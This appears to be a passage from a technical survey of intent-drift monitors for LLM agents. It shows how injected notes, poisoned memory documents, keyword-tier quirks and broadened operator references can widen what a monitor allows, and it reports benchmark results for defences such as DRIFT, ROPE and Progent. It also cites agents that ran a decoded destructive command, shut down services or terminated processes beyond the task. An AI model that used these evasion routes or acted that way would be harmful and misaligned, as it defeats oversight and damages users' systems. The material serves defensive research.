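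| Tier | Examples of keywords | Operations that raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Read | read, analyze, query, list | Read |
| Write | write, create, update, edit | Read and write |
| Admin | manage, configure, deploy, delete | All |
| Unknown | No keyword found | All, because detection does not run |

If the intent contains keywords from several tiers, the highest tier applies. In the guide's example, "read and manage servers" goes into the Admin tier. Since each of the first three tiers allows everything in the tier before it, moving up a tier is widening as defined above.

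Ordinary wording can also switch detection off. "Run the quality check and post a summary" contains none of the default keywords, so under the guide's rules the data-quality agent would run without drift detection. "Query the customers table and update the dashboard" would put the session in the Write tier, where a grant would raise an alarm if Arbiter classed the tool as administrative. Adding "and manage audit access" would move the session to the Admin tier and prevent that alarm. Operators can change the keyword lists to suit their vocabulary.

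Arbiter's other controls limit the damage. A separate policy engine must allow a tool call before drift detection examines it, so a broad declaration does not give the agent new tools. By default, though, Arbiter only logs drift alarms and lets the calls proceed unless the operator turns on blocking.

Arbiter's *Security Model* contradicts the guide, saying that all tiers are subject to detection and that Admin sessions still flag deletions. It also says that Arbiter does not defend against prompt injection, because the software has no access to the agent's reasoning or conversation.

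### Summarising the intent from a mixed context

Sometimes a separate model writes the reference, but this does not help if that model reads the same planted text. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, which generates a policy from the user's request and any context that the developer has marked as trusted. More context can make the policy more accurate, but it also gives attackers more ways to influence the model that writes it. For the data-quality agent, giving that model the contents of the customers table might help it specify the right checks, but would also expose it to the attacker's note.

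AgentTether, the reliability tool described earlier, has a similar weakness. Its reference includes guidance that a language model wrote after examining a failed run. If the agent had read the note during that run, the guidance might tell it to do the "audit step" next time. The same could happen when software summarises a long session and uses the summary in place of the original request. Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether without an attacker, so their results do not show how often this would occur.

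*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that avoids untrusted context by writing the policy from only the user's prompt and the tools' documentation. The paper concludes that attackers have no way to influence the policy, which is true only if the documentation is trustworthy. Agents can load tools from outside suppliers, and Sakib and colleagues found that some models followed injections in tool descriptions much more often than in tool outputs. An operator using this design would need to review tool descriptions before they reach the model that writes the policy.

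### Rebuilding the reference during the session

A reference written once can be too narrow for a task whose details emerge along the way. In the main example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a particular email. At first, Progent allows only a search for that email. The policy then changes as the agent works:

1. The agent reads the to-do list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on the messaging service Slack. The updater proposes tools for reading email, looking up Slack details and posting messages. This is an expansion.
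2. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The updater restricts Slack messages to that recipient. This is a narrowing.
3. The agent reads the recent emails, one of which contains an injection to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the injection fools the updater, it proposes a tool for sending email. This is another expansion.

Both expansions come from text in emails. The solver can identify them as expansions, but it cannot determine that the user wanted only the one in step 1. Whoever approves expansions has to make that distinction, and an operator who configures Progent to approve all of them loses the protection.

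Progent has to reread tool outputs partly because its rules apply to individual calls. *Sapien* uses a policy that can refer to earlier events in the session, so its rules can adapt as the agent works without a language model rewriting them.

Even a fixed policy can allow different actions as the context changes. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a method for enforcing policies while a model generates its output. It writes the permitted set as C(*S*ᵤ, *c*), where *S*ᵤ is the policy for the user's task *u*, and *c* contains the task and the information returned by tools. If a policy contains the rule "send the report to the contact named in the file", an attacker who adds a second contact to the file may enlarge the permitted set without changing the policy.

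### Relearning what counts as normal

References learned from past runs can also widen. Agent-Sentry, which learns rules from both harmless runs and attacks, stopped blocking some patterns automatically after they appeared in more harmless runs. If an attacker could get a harmful run labelled as harmless, the system might learn to allow the harmful pattern in the same way.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) tests attacks on SED, a system that learns defensive rules from experience. The researchers tried five direct ways to corrupt it, including planting instructions in the learned policy and adding false records of harmful actions, but none worked reliably. They succeeded by giving SED a genuinely harmful run, from which its normal learning process derived a rule that was too broad.

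Because the rule was defensive, it probably leads to more blocking, which narrows what the agent may do. The study therefore shows that an attacker can change the scope of a learned policy, but not that an attacker can widen it. An attacker might still benefit if the extra false alarms led an operator to relax the policy.

### Following a document

The user can also widen the reference by telling the agent to follow a document. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a report to a certain address. Sending the report is part of the task if the user told the agent to follow the document, but if the user asked for a summary, the instruction is only content to report. A monitor therefore needs to know the user's request to classify the instruction.

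Two attacks that other researchers demonstrated on real products, and that Chang and colleagues analyse, exploit this kind of delegation:

- **A setup guide.** A user asked Claude to follow the instructions in a PDF, and one of the steps contained a destructive command. Claude rejected the command in plain form but decoded and ran a disguised version.
- **A software issue.** A user asked an agent to resolve an issue in a public code repository. The attacker had written the issue so that the agent copied information from private repositories into a public proposal for a code change.

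In both cases, the harmful action was presented as part of the work the user had requested. If the reference is "follow the setup guide", a monitor has little reason to reject a step in the guide. A narrower reference could limit the agent to installing one named program, but the user may not know in advance which steps are necessary.

Pasting text into a request can have the same effect. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes INTENTFLOW, which checks the arguments of each tool call against the user's request. It treats any value written in the request as supplied by the user, even if the same value appears in a document that contains an injection. A user who pastes in an email thread may therefore authorise every address in it, although INTENTFLOW applies a stricter test to the network endpoints an agent can contact.

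### Planted memory and later sessions

Many agents keep notes, preferences or documents between sessions. An attacker's text can enter this memory in one session and become part of the reference in a later one, when the agent may have no record of where the text came from.

In a May 2026 paper, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues studied this problem by building a system of three agents that retrieve company policies, summarise them and write reports. The agents share a document store, and their outputs go back into it after each session. The researchers added a false document, written as an ordinary compliance policy, to the 90 genuine ones in the store. The false policy led agents to include customer or patient identifiers that they should have left out.

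The attacker uploads the document through the normal interface, and the system stores it without labeling its origin. Agents in later sessions retrieve it alongside genuine policies and comply with it. The attacker needs no access to the model or to users' requests.

The researchers tested 70 false policies and kept the 65 that met their criteria, including a measurable effect on the main model. On average, these increased the share of agent outputs containing a prohibited identifier by 51 to 69 percentage points, depending on the model. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main model's reasoning cited the false policy as its authority. In a longer test of 14 especially effective policies, the safety measure fell to 19.3% of its starting value within five sessions and was still at that level after 20 sessions.

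Content filters were a weak defence because the documents resembled real policies. Two of the four filters, including one trained to detect memory poisoning, flagged nothing. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports. The paper's abstract overstates these results by reporting zero detections for all four filters.

Tracking where each document came from worked much better. The researchers attached a permanent label to each external document and removed any instructions from the document when an agent retrieved it. This blocked 107 of 110 attack cases. An existing defence that kept its labels only for the current session lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

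The permanent labels have limits. Two models sometimes kept including patient identifiers after the system had removed the instructions, apparently because they inferred the practice from earlier reports. An attacker could also rephrase the instructions to avoid the patterns the system removes. And if an agent summarises an external document, the system may store the summary as an internal one, which erases the warning about its origin.

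Ahad and colleagues did not test a drift monitor, but a monitor that took its reference from the same store could retrieve the same false policy. In Microsoft's Intent Profile, a false company policy would override the other sources. Copty and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the sources are authentic.

Memory attacks also occur outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft security team that found 31 companies in 14 industries planting text in the memory of AI assistants. Chang and colleagues analyse another case, in which researchers attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot with a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested, then asked if the summary was helpful. Whether the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored the attacker's instruction, which affected later conversations. A monitor that treats the user's messages as authorisation would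 have found a genuine message immediately before the memory changed.

### On-topic and agent-modifying injections

Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. An injection is "on-topic" if it is meant to make an unauthorised change to the information or actions involved in the user's task. For example, it might instruct an agent to report a false total when summarising an invoice. An injection is "agent-modifying" if it is meant to make a lasting change to the agent's memories, preferences, skills or configuration.

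An injection can fit either category without widening the reference. The false total can pass the monitor under an unchanged reference, because the agent still reads the invoice and writes a summary. But an on-topic injection can make a wider reference look natural, since an audit sounds related to a data-quality check. An agent-modifying injection can widen the reference for later sessions if the monitor uses the stored information. The classification has no separate dimension for whether an injection changes the monitor's reference, so tests could cover all nine dimensions without testing for widening.

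Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that most focus on injections that are visible, come in one piece, have no trigger condition and make no lasting change to the agent. Of the 144 possible pairs of these categories, 19 appeared in none of the benchmarks.

One experiment tested whether this matters, using 40 AgentDojo cases and a new variant of each. The new injections were on-topic and conditional, and they changed only the content of an action or reply. GPT-5.6-Luna followed none of the original injections, but 17.5% of the new ones succeeded when it had no added defence.

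| Defence | Attack success, original cases | Attack success, new variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.5% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 2.5% |
| PromptArmor, which removes injected instructions | 0% | 7.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 20% |

CaMeL stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks with it, versus 90% with PromptArmor. MELON gave no measurable protection. A conditional injection may do nothing during MELON's masked run, because its condition is not met.

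With only 40 cases, each success changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The generator could alter the user's task as well as the injection, so the injection alone may not explain the difference between the two sets. The results still suggest that a low score on the usual AgentDojo attacks is weak evidence of how an agent would handle injections closely tied to the user's task.

### What researchers have measured

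Most studies of injection defences assume the attacker cannot change the user's objective. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026), which covers attacks on the arguments of tool calls, assumes the attacker cannot modify the original request. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) treats the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent. *AgentVisor* (2026) treats the request as harmless when an injection arrives through outside content. Shavit's intent-graph paper trusts the graph as well as the request.

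This is reasonable when the reference is what the user typed, but it leaves out systems that later summarise, rebuild or retrieve the reference from material an attacker can influence. Sinha and Zaharia identify this danger, but their demonstration does not measure it, because they asked their agent directly to widen its intent and the software gave it no way to do so.

The closest direct test is in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). It used injections intended to widen Progent's list of permitted calls, based on attacks that its developers had tried against the model that updates Progent's policies. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, running on AgentDojo.

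| Condition | Attack success, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, no defence | 25.8% |
| Ordinary attack, Progent | 4.2% |
| Attack adapted to Progent, Progent | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did no better than the ordinary one. That is encouraging for Progent, but attack success alone does not show whether the injection failed to widen the policy or failed to get the agent to attempt the harmful action. Narisetty and colleagues describe their result as one small data point from a weak model and a single type of attack.

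Ameur and colleagues tested INTENTFLOW against ten "intent poisoning" attacks, which use text that imitates the fields of its record of what the user authorised. INTENTFLOW blocked all ten, but its developers had strengthened it with these kinds of attack in mind. The benchmark also supplied correct records of the user's intent, so the attacks did not test whether planted text could corrupt a record while a model was creating it. INTENTFLOW creates the record from the request alone, and the researchers leave errors in that step out of scope.

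Their main experiment better shows the effect of a broad reference. It applied different checks to the same 200 attacks and 200 harmless tasks. One check required only the right type of action, so a request to email a manager would allow an email to anyone. A narrower check required recipients, participants, file paths and endpoints to match the user's request.

| What the reference specifies | Attacks that got through | Harmless tasks allowed |
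|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Recipients, participants, paths and endpoints | 74 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The broad reference stopped no attacks, while the narrower one stopped 126 without blocking any harmless task. The gap is large partly because the researchers designed the attacks to use the right tool with a wrong value. They also set the breadth of the reference themselves rather than widening it through an injection. The experiment still shows how much protection can disappear when a reference loses detail.

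Repeated searches up to late 2026 found no published experiment that measures a monitor's detection rate before and after an injection widens its reference. Such an experiment would need to establish how often the injection succeeds in widening the reference and how many attacks the monitor then misses. If *w* is the chance of successful widening, *m* is the miss rate with the original reference and *m*′ is the miss rate with the wider one, the overall miss rate is

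(1 − *w*)*m* + *wm*′

For instance, suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks with a sound reference and 95% with a widened one. If one injection in ten widens the reference, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, almost three times the 5% rate. These numbers are invented, and no study provides *w* and *m*′ for the same system. Researchers could estimate *m*′ with fairly little effort by rerunning a monitor on recorded attacks with a broader reference. To estimate *w*, they would need to attack the process that creates or updates the reference.

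### Vague requests have a similar effect

A reference can be too broad from the start, even without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the autonomous agent OpenClaw, describes a case where the agent was asked for a basic security diagnosis and ended up changing firewall rules and shutting down services. Each action could be justified by what had come before, but together they caused a complete system outage.

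A monitor could have missed the problem because changing a firewall can plausibly be part of securing a system. A request that was vague from the start has no narrower original to restore, unlike a reference that an injection has widened.

A system can refuse whatever the request leaves unclear, but this can block a lot of legitimate work. In a separate test of endpoints, the strict version of INTENTFLOW stopped all 30 attacks but allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests, because it often could not match the endpoint in a tool call to the user's words. A less strict variant allowed no more harmless requests and let 5 of the 30 attacks through. A vague request also gives an attacker room to act without changing the reference. If the user has asked the data-quality agent to do "whatever the audit needs", the attacker only has to plant a step that looks like part of an audit.

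## Telling a changed request from an attack, and re-anchoring the session

When an agent's action doesn't fit the reference, either the action is wrong or the reference is out of date. A monitor that always treats the action as wrong will block users who change their minds and agents that discover a necessary step partway through the work. A monitor that can update its reference avoids this, but an attacker can then try to pass off a planted instruction as a reason for an update.

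Users change a request in their own messages, but the agent usually learns that a task needs an unforeseen step from a web page, file or email. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require this kind of replanning, so a defence can score well on that benchmark by holding the agent to its first plan.

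*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which the information an agent needs to finish a task arrives through the same channels that attackers use. The request alone may not determine the right action, but the retrieved text cannot establish its own trustworthiness.

Prompt injections succeed most often when the user's request leaves the most to outside text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the request specifies. Some requests give the action and all its details, some leave details such as the payee to a file, and some leave the action itself to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. Against an undefended GPT-4o mini agent, standard injections succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the request left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups.

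### How users change their requests

Zhang and colleagues studied changes that come from the user, with no attacker involved. They represent a request as a set of goals, *G*, which the user can edit in three ways:

- **Add** a goal *g*: *G* becomes *G* ∪ {*g*}.
- **Delete** a goal *g*: *G* becomes *G* \ {*g*}.
- **Replace** *g* with *g*′: *G* becomes (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}.

Their benchmark turns tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, mathematics, database queries and tool calls, into conversations. A language model plays the user and reveals the task through a series of edits, later replacing some details and withdrawing some constraints. The researchers included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade.

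Eight models each attempted 125 tasks. They fully solved 57.6% to 64.0% of the tasks, depending on the model, when they received the final request directly, but 18.4% to 26.4% when they had to work out the same request from the hardest conversations.

Conversation length alone could have caused this fall, so the researchers built a control that stated the final request in the first message, then added neutral messages to match the number of turns in the edited version. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 when the request changed, so most of the loss came with the changes rather than the extra turns. The size of the loss is less certain, because the paper reports average scores of both 0.240 and 0.367 for this model at medium difficulty.

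In failed runs, agents often left the withdrawn goal out of the final answer but still got the answer wrong. When a user replaced a value in a tool-calling task, a common error was to put the new value in the wrong argument. Even with a correctly updated reference, a monitor that checks arguments could flag this as a possible attack, although the agent had only misunderstood a genuine change.

A monitor that doesn't update its reference will flag work the user has added, as in the earlier example of access for a colleague. It will also allow work the user has withdrawn. For example, if the user tells the data-quality agent not to post its summary after all, a monitor that still uses the first message will let the post through.

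The type of edit doesn't show whether a change is safe. The following changes to the data-quality task are invented.

| Proposed change | Source | Edit | Effect on what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the summary | User | Delete a goal | Narrows it |
| Use the finance dashboard instead of the team's | User | Replace a goal | Removes one action and adds another |
| Drop the ban on outside addresses | User | Delete a restriction | Widens it |
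| Give a colleague access to the table | User | Add a goal | Widens it |
| Support the external audit | Note in the customers table | Add a goal | Widens it |

Deleting one of the user's goals can widen the reference, because some of those goals may be restrictions. The last two changes are the same kind of edit, so a monitor needs a record of both what changed and where each change came from.

Zhang and colleagues also built a tracker that lists what the user wants, updates the list after each user message, and removes conclusions that depended on a withdrawn goal. The tracker raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, and a model with 9 billion parameters did the tracking about as well as one with 122 billion. However, a general recap using the same amount of computing did about as well as the tracker. A monitor could use such a list as its reference, but nobody has tested this tracker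 against injections. An operator would have to keep tool outputs out of the tracker's input, or a planted note could be listed as one of the user's goals.

### DRIFT's plan and its revisions

Some changes come from the task itself and not from the user. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, designed a defence that makes a plan from the request and allows limited revisions while the agent works:

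1. **Planning.** Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model lists the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task. It also writes a checklist for the arguments of each call. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist rules out a booking from London to New York.
2. **Checking.** DRIFT compares each proposed call with the planned sequence and the checklist. A call that fits both can go ahead.
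3. **Sorting.** If the call departs from the planned sequence, a language model classifies the tool from its description. "Read" tools only retrieve data, "write" tools change data, and "execute" tools interact with third parties, for example by sending an email.
4. **Revising.** DRIFT allows unplanned read calls automatically. For a write or execute call, a model called the validator decides whether the new sequence still serves the user's query. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. If not, DRIFT asks the user.
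5. **Masking.** Another model compares each tool output with the user's query and lists any instructions that conflict with it. Ordinary code then removes them before the output enters the agent's memory.

Masking can also stop attacks that involve no unusual tool call. In one AgentDojo case, a planted hotel review got the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. Every call the agent made was legitimate, so only masking could stop the attack.

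Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini as the agent.

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan with revisions | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Plan with revisions and masking | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
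| Masking only | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

Allowing revisions to the reference recovered about three quarters of the ordinary work lost under the fixed plan, but made attacks two and a half times as likely to succeed. Adding masking brought the attack success rate below its level under the fixed plan. The full system also reduced attack success from 51.7% to 1.7% with GPT-4o and from 37.1% to 1.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

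Li and colleagues counted each of DRIFT's requests for user approval as a refusal, so their experiment didn't test what happens when a user answers. A real deployment might complete more tasks, but it would also depend on users to reject the attacker's calls.

### Who can influence a revision

The published instructions for DRIFT's validator give it the original plan, the current sequence of calls and the user's query, but not tool outputs. The validator therefore doesn't see a note that an attacker places in a tool output. The attacker can still influence the validator through the agent, which reads the note and then proposes a call.

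In the data-quality example, the validator should reject the planted grant, but it may approve it if the query also mentions "any related audit steps". One wrong approval would add the grant to the plan, widening the reference that later calls are checked against.

Restricting the validator's input also gives it less information. Its instructions describe the current sequence as a list of functions and don't mention their arguments. If the software follows those instructions exactly, the validator can tell that the agent is trying to grant access, but not to whom. The checklist helps little at this stage, because the planner wrote it only for the calls it expected.

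Two other parts of the design could let harmful calls through. Unplanned read calls always pass, which carries the same risk as the intent graph's exemption for local reads. The model that sorts the tools relies on their descriptions, so a misleading description from an outside supplier might cause it to misclassify a tool that changes data as read-only. AgentDojo's standard attacks don't test either weakness.

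DRIFT also checks every departure against the user's original query. This works when the agent meets an unexpected login page, but not when the user asks for something new halfway through. To handle a changed request, the system would have to confirm that later messages came from the user and then pass them to the planner and validator.

Later tests of DRIFT found higher attack success rates and larger drops in ordinary task completion. Li and colleagues' adaptive attacks had targeted the masking step and raised attack success only from 1.35% to about 2%. AutoDojo rewrites its injections based on whether they succeed against the whole system. When Ma and colleagues used it on three of AgentDojo's four settings, attack success against DRIFT rose from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. DRIFT also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5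 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

The losses were large on AgentDyn too, where each of the 60 tasks requires replanning and contains at least one useful instruction from a third party. With GPT-4o, DRIFT cut attack success from 37.8% to 0.8%, but when there was no attack the agent completed only 30.0% of tasks, down from 53.3% with no defence. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, completed none. DRIFT and AgentDyn share several authors, so this unfavourable result did not come from a rival group.

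### Checking the source of a change

ROPE, from some of the same researchers, relies less on whether a new step sounds plausible. Before the task starts, a language model reads only trusted input and decides which sources may supply the value of each sensitive argument. During the run, ordinary code labels each text with its source, using evidence such as an authenticated sender address. A call that changes something can go ahead only if the value of each sensitive argument appears in a text from an accepted source.

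If the user asks the data-quality agent to give access to the analyst named in Alice's email, ROPE can accept an address from a message that the mail system has authenticated as Alice's. It would reject one from a customer comment signed "Alice". The rule stays fixed, but the set of accepted texts grows as the agent works, so the agent can use new information without anyone rewriting the reference.

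On AgentDyn, an agent using GPT-4o mini completed 36.7% of tasks under ROPE, 18.3% under DRIFT and 46.7% with no defence. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time under ROPE and 49.6% with no defence. These results come from ROPE's developers, who assume that attackers cannot alter the user's request, forge an authenticated source or supply a malicious tool.

Knowing who sent a text doesn't show that everything in it is safe. If Alice's email quotes a message from an attacker, an accepted text may contain the attacker's address. Many useful instructions also come from sources with no authenticated author, such as public web pages. For those, someone still has to decide whether the new step belongs to the task.

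### The cost of false alarms

When a monitor flags a legitimate change, someone has to review it or the work stops. In October 2026, the data company Snowflake published figures from a detector that examines complete agent sessions. The company's reviewers checked 610 flagged sessions from its internal data.

| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
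| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |

Unlike an intent drift monitor, this detector looks mainly for people who direct an agent towards cyber misuse. Snowflake did not design it as a general detector of misbehaving agents, but the confirmed cases included some agents that had gone beyond what the user asked. Snowflake cautions that the figures do not measure accuracy in production, partly because the detector selected the sessions for review.

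The review is still relevant because the false alarms came from legitimate work that looked risky, such as permission checks and defensive security reviews. Snowflake concluded that the type of activity and the model's confidence were poor substitutes for context. Reviewers needed to know who started the work, whether that person had authority, what they asked for and what effect the agent had.

Another version of the post leaves out the 610 sessions and reports a trial on about 12,000 agent runs by engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. One had a real problem, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were doing ordinary software development. Snowflake now processes about 18,000 runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which could still be up to 36 a day.

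As the earlier example of 9 real alarms and 200 false ones showed, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In general, if π is the share of sessions that contain an attack, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

With roughly that example's rates (one attack per 1,000 sessions, 90% detection and 2% false alarms), the share of alarms that are real attacks is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998), or about 4%. A hypothetical deployment with these rates would raise 2,088 alarms in 100,000 sessions, which would take 174 hours to review at five minutes each. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

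With so many false alarms, reviewers pay less attention to each one, which is called alarm fatigue, and the operator is tempted to broaden the reference. If most alarms concern permission changes, adding "manage permissions as needed" to the reference will remove those alarms. Suppose this reduces the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% but also reduces the detection rate from 90% to 60%.

| Per 100,000 sessions | Original reference | Broader reference |
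|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,998 | 500 |
| Real alarms | 90 | 60 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 40 |

The alarm figures look better with the broader reference, but they don't include missed attacks, which have quadrupled. To notice the increase, the operator would have to run known attacks through the monitor before and after editing the reference.

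This kind of widening needs no injection, and it can outlast one because the operator's edit may apply to every later session. A narrow exception is safer, such as letting one maintenance agent grant access to named internal groups. Giving the monitor information about roles and authorised projects can also reduce false alarms without allowing everyone to take the same action.

### Restating the task to the agent

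Re-anchoring means returning a running session to an authentic statement of intent. The simplest method is to repeat the task to the agent, for example after each tool call. Tests of this method against injections have had mixed results.

| Test | Agent | Attack success without restating | Attack success with restating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini | 30.7% | 15.5% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% | 31.2% |
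| AgentDyn | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| AgentDyn | Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 23.9% |

In Li and colleagues' AgentDojo comparison with DRIFT, restating halved attack success but used more than six times as many tokens. It helped little on the longer AgentDyn tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse. Restating can still improve ordinary work, as it did for GPT-4o, which completed 63.3% of AgentDyn tasks, up from 53.3% without it.

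Zhang and colleagues tested agents on simulated delivery and travel tasks in which the user changed the request and there was no attacker. Restating the final request raised the average score from 0.594 to 0.720. The share of tasks completed in full stayed at 19%, so the agents met more of the requirements without finishing more of the tasks.

A reminder's effect may fade, as it did with AgentTether's guidance. Two studies of persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving as the character or assistant it was told to be, offer a rough comparison. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), simulated conversations began with an average score of about 27 on a behaviour scale. The score fell to 7.6 without reminders, to 13.2 when the full persona was repeated at fixed points, and to 12.9 when it was repeated only after drift appeared. An instruction about the specific behaviour that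 had drifted worked better, with a final score of 18.9. A security reminder might likewise work better if it describes how the agent has strayed from the task than if it repeats the whole task.

*ContextEcho* (2026) found that in long programming sessions, the effect of repeating the opening goal word for word faded over the next 100 messages. But the study measured the agent's persona, so it doesn't show that the agent lost track of its task.

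None of these tests started with a widened reference. Suppose an injection has changed "check and summarise" to "support the audit of this table". If the software restates the stored reference, it gives the agent the attacker's version of the task as a trusted instruction. An agent that had ignored the planted note might now act on it. Restating the user's original words avoids this, but the monitor will keep allowing the grant until someone corrects its reference too.

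### Resetting the monitor

A reset replaces the monitor's reference with the last statement the system can trace to the user. In the audit example, this restores "check and summarise", so any later attempt to grant outside access raises an alarm again.

Resetting the monitor requires a statement of the user's intent saved before the widening. If the user pasted the planted note into the first request, the authenticated statement already contains it, so there is no clean version to restore. The saved statement must also include every genuine change so far. Going back to the first message would drop the user's later request to give a colleague access, while using only the latest message might leave the monitor with nothing more than "yes, go ahead". A list of current goals, each recorded with its source message, would avoid both problems.

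Even after an operator resets the monitor, the agent's context may still contain the planted note and any plan based on it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 0.549 when it received a fully accurate final request along with the old conversation, compared with 0.778 when it received the request alone. No attacker was involved, but the result suggests that outdated text can keep causing errors even after the model receives the right task. An operator should therefore remove the planted text and the plans that depend on it, or restart the agent with a clean context.

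A reset also doesn't undo actions that the widened reference allowed. The operator can find them by rerunning the monitor on the session's log with the restored reference. If the agent granted access to the attacker, this check should flag the grant so that someone can revoke it.

### Pausing for the user to confirm

Only the user can say whether an unexpected change was wanted. Microsoft recommends pausing a session that has drifted until a person re-authenticates, but its guide gives no measurements of how well this works. Re-authentication establishes who is present but does not confirm that the monitor has the right reference. A user who logs in again and clicks "continue" may approve a widened task without noticing the change.

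The confirmation prompt therefore has to show what changed. A prompt like "Continue supporting the audit?" presents the attacker's claim as fact. A better prompt would show the user's original request, the proposed addition, the text the addition came from and the exact action, such as giving a named outside address access to the customers table. Software outside the agent should write this prompt, because an agent that has read the planted note may repeat the note's justification.

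Frequent pauses would cause alarm fatigue, as other reviews do. In the invented deployment, users would face 2,088 pauses, 90 of them for real attacks. If users stopped those attacks at the same 13.6% rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the pauses would prevent about 12 of the deployment's 100 attacks. A clearer prompt might do better, and the operator could pause only for changes that widen the reference and lead to actions that are hard to reverse.

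Asking the user a question can also give an attacker an opening, because an agent waiting for an answer may accept one from a document it reads. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *ASPI*, which found that agents became much more vulnerable to injection while seeking clarification. The system should accept the answer only through the user's own channel and stop the agent from reading outside content until the answer arrives.

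| Form of re-anchoring | The agent has strayed but the reference is sound | The reference has already been widened |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the stored reference to the agent | May help for a while | Repeats the attacker's version of the task |
| Restate the user's original words to the agent | May help for a while | May help the agent, but the monitor still allows the attacker's action |
| Reset the monitor to the last authenticated statement | Changes little | Restores the alarm if the statement predates the widening |
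| Pause for the user to confirm | Lets the user correct the agent | Works if the user can see the change and rejects it |

Resetting and pausing are more likely than restating to correct a widened reference, but there appear to be no published measurements of how much either reduces attacks. DRIFT's evaluation replaced the user's decision with an automatic refusal. In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to complete every task without asking. A direct test would start with a widened reference, apply each form of re-anchoring, and measure how many attacks the monitor then catches and how many of the user's genuine changes remain.

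## Approving, fixing and signing the intent

Re-anchoring repairs a reference after it has gone wrong. A system can also try to prevent the reference from being widened by having a person approve the intent, by allowing the intent to narrow the agent's permissions but not expand them, or by signing the intent so that later changes can be detected. Each method prevents one way of widening the reference but still allows another.

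| Protection | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the intent | The agent sets a broad intent on its own | The person approves a draft that is too broad |
| The intent can only narrow permissions | The intent gives the agent powers it did not have | The intent is narrower than the permissions but broader than the request |
| A trusted party signs the intent | Someone changes the intent after approval | The intent was too broad when it was signed |

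### Omnigent: approving a drafted intent

Omnigent is the Databricks software that stopped the planted grant in the data-quality example. According to Sinha and Zaharia, the user describes the task in plain language, and the agent turns the description into a policy that takes effect once the user approves it. If the agent works without a user present, its owner writes the intent into the agent's specification, which the agent cannot change while running.

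Each time the agent proposes a tool call, Omnigent compares it with the policy and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Permitted:** the call serves the purpose that the user approved, so it goes ahead.
- **Consent-required:** the action is sensitive, so Omnigent pauses and asks a person.
- **Denied:** the action is outside the declared purpose. This is also the verdict for anything the intent doesn't permit.

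In the demonstration, the policy allowed the agent to read the customers table, required consent for the dashboard post, and denied the grant. A person gave consent for the post.

Several policies can apply to one session, and a single denial is enough to block an action. If *A*ᵢ is the set of actions that policy *i* does not deny, the agent can take only the actions in

*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

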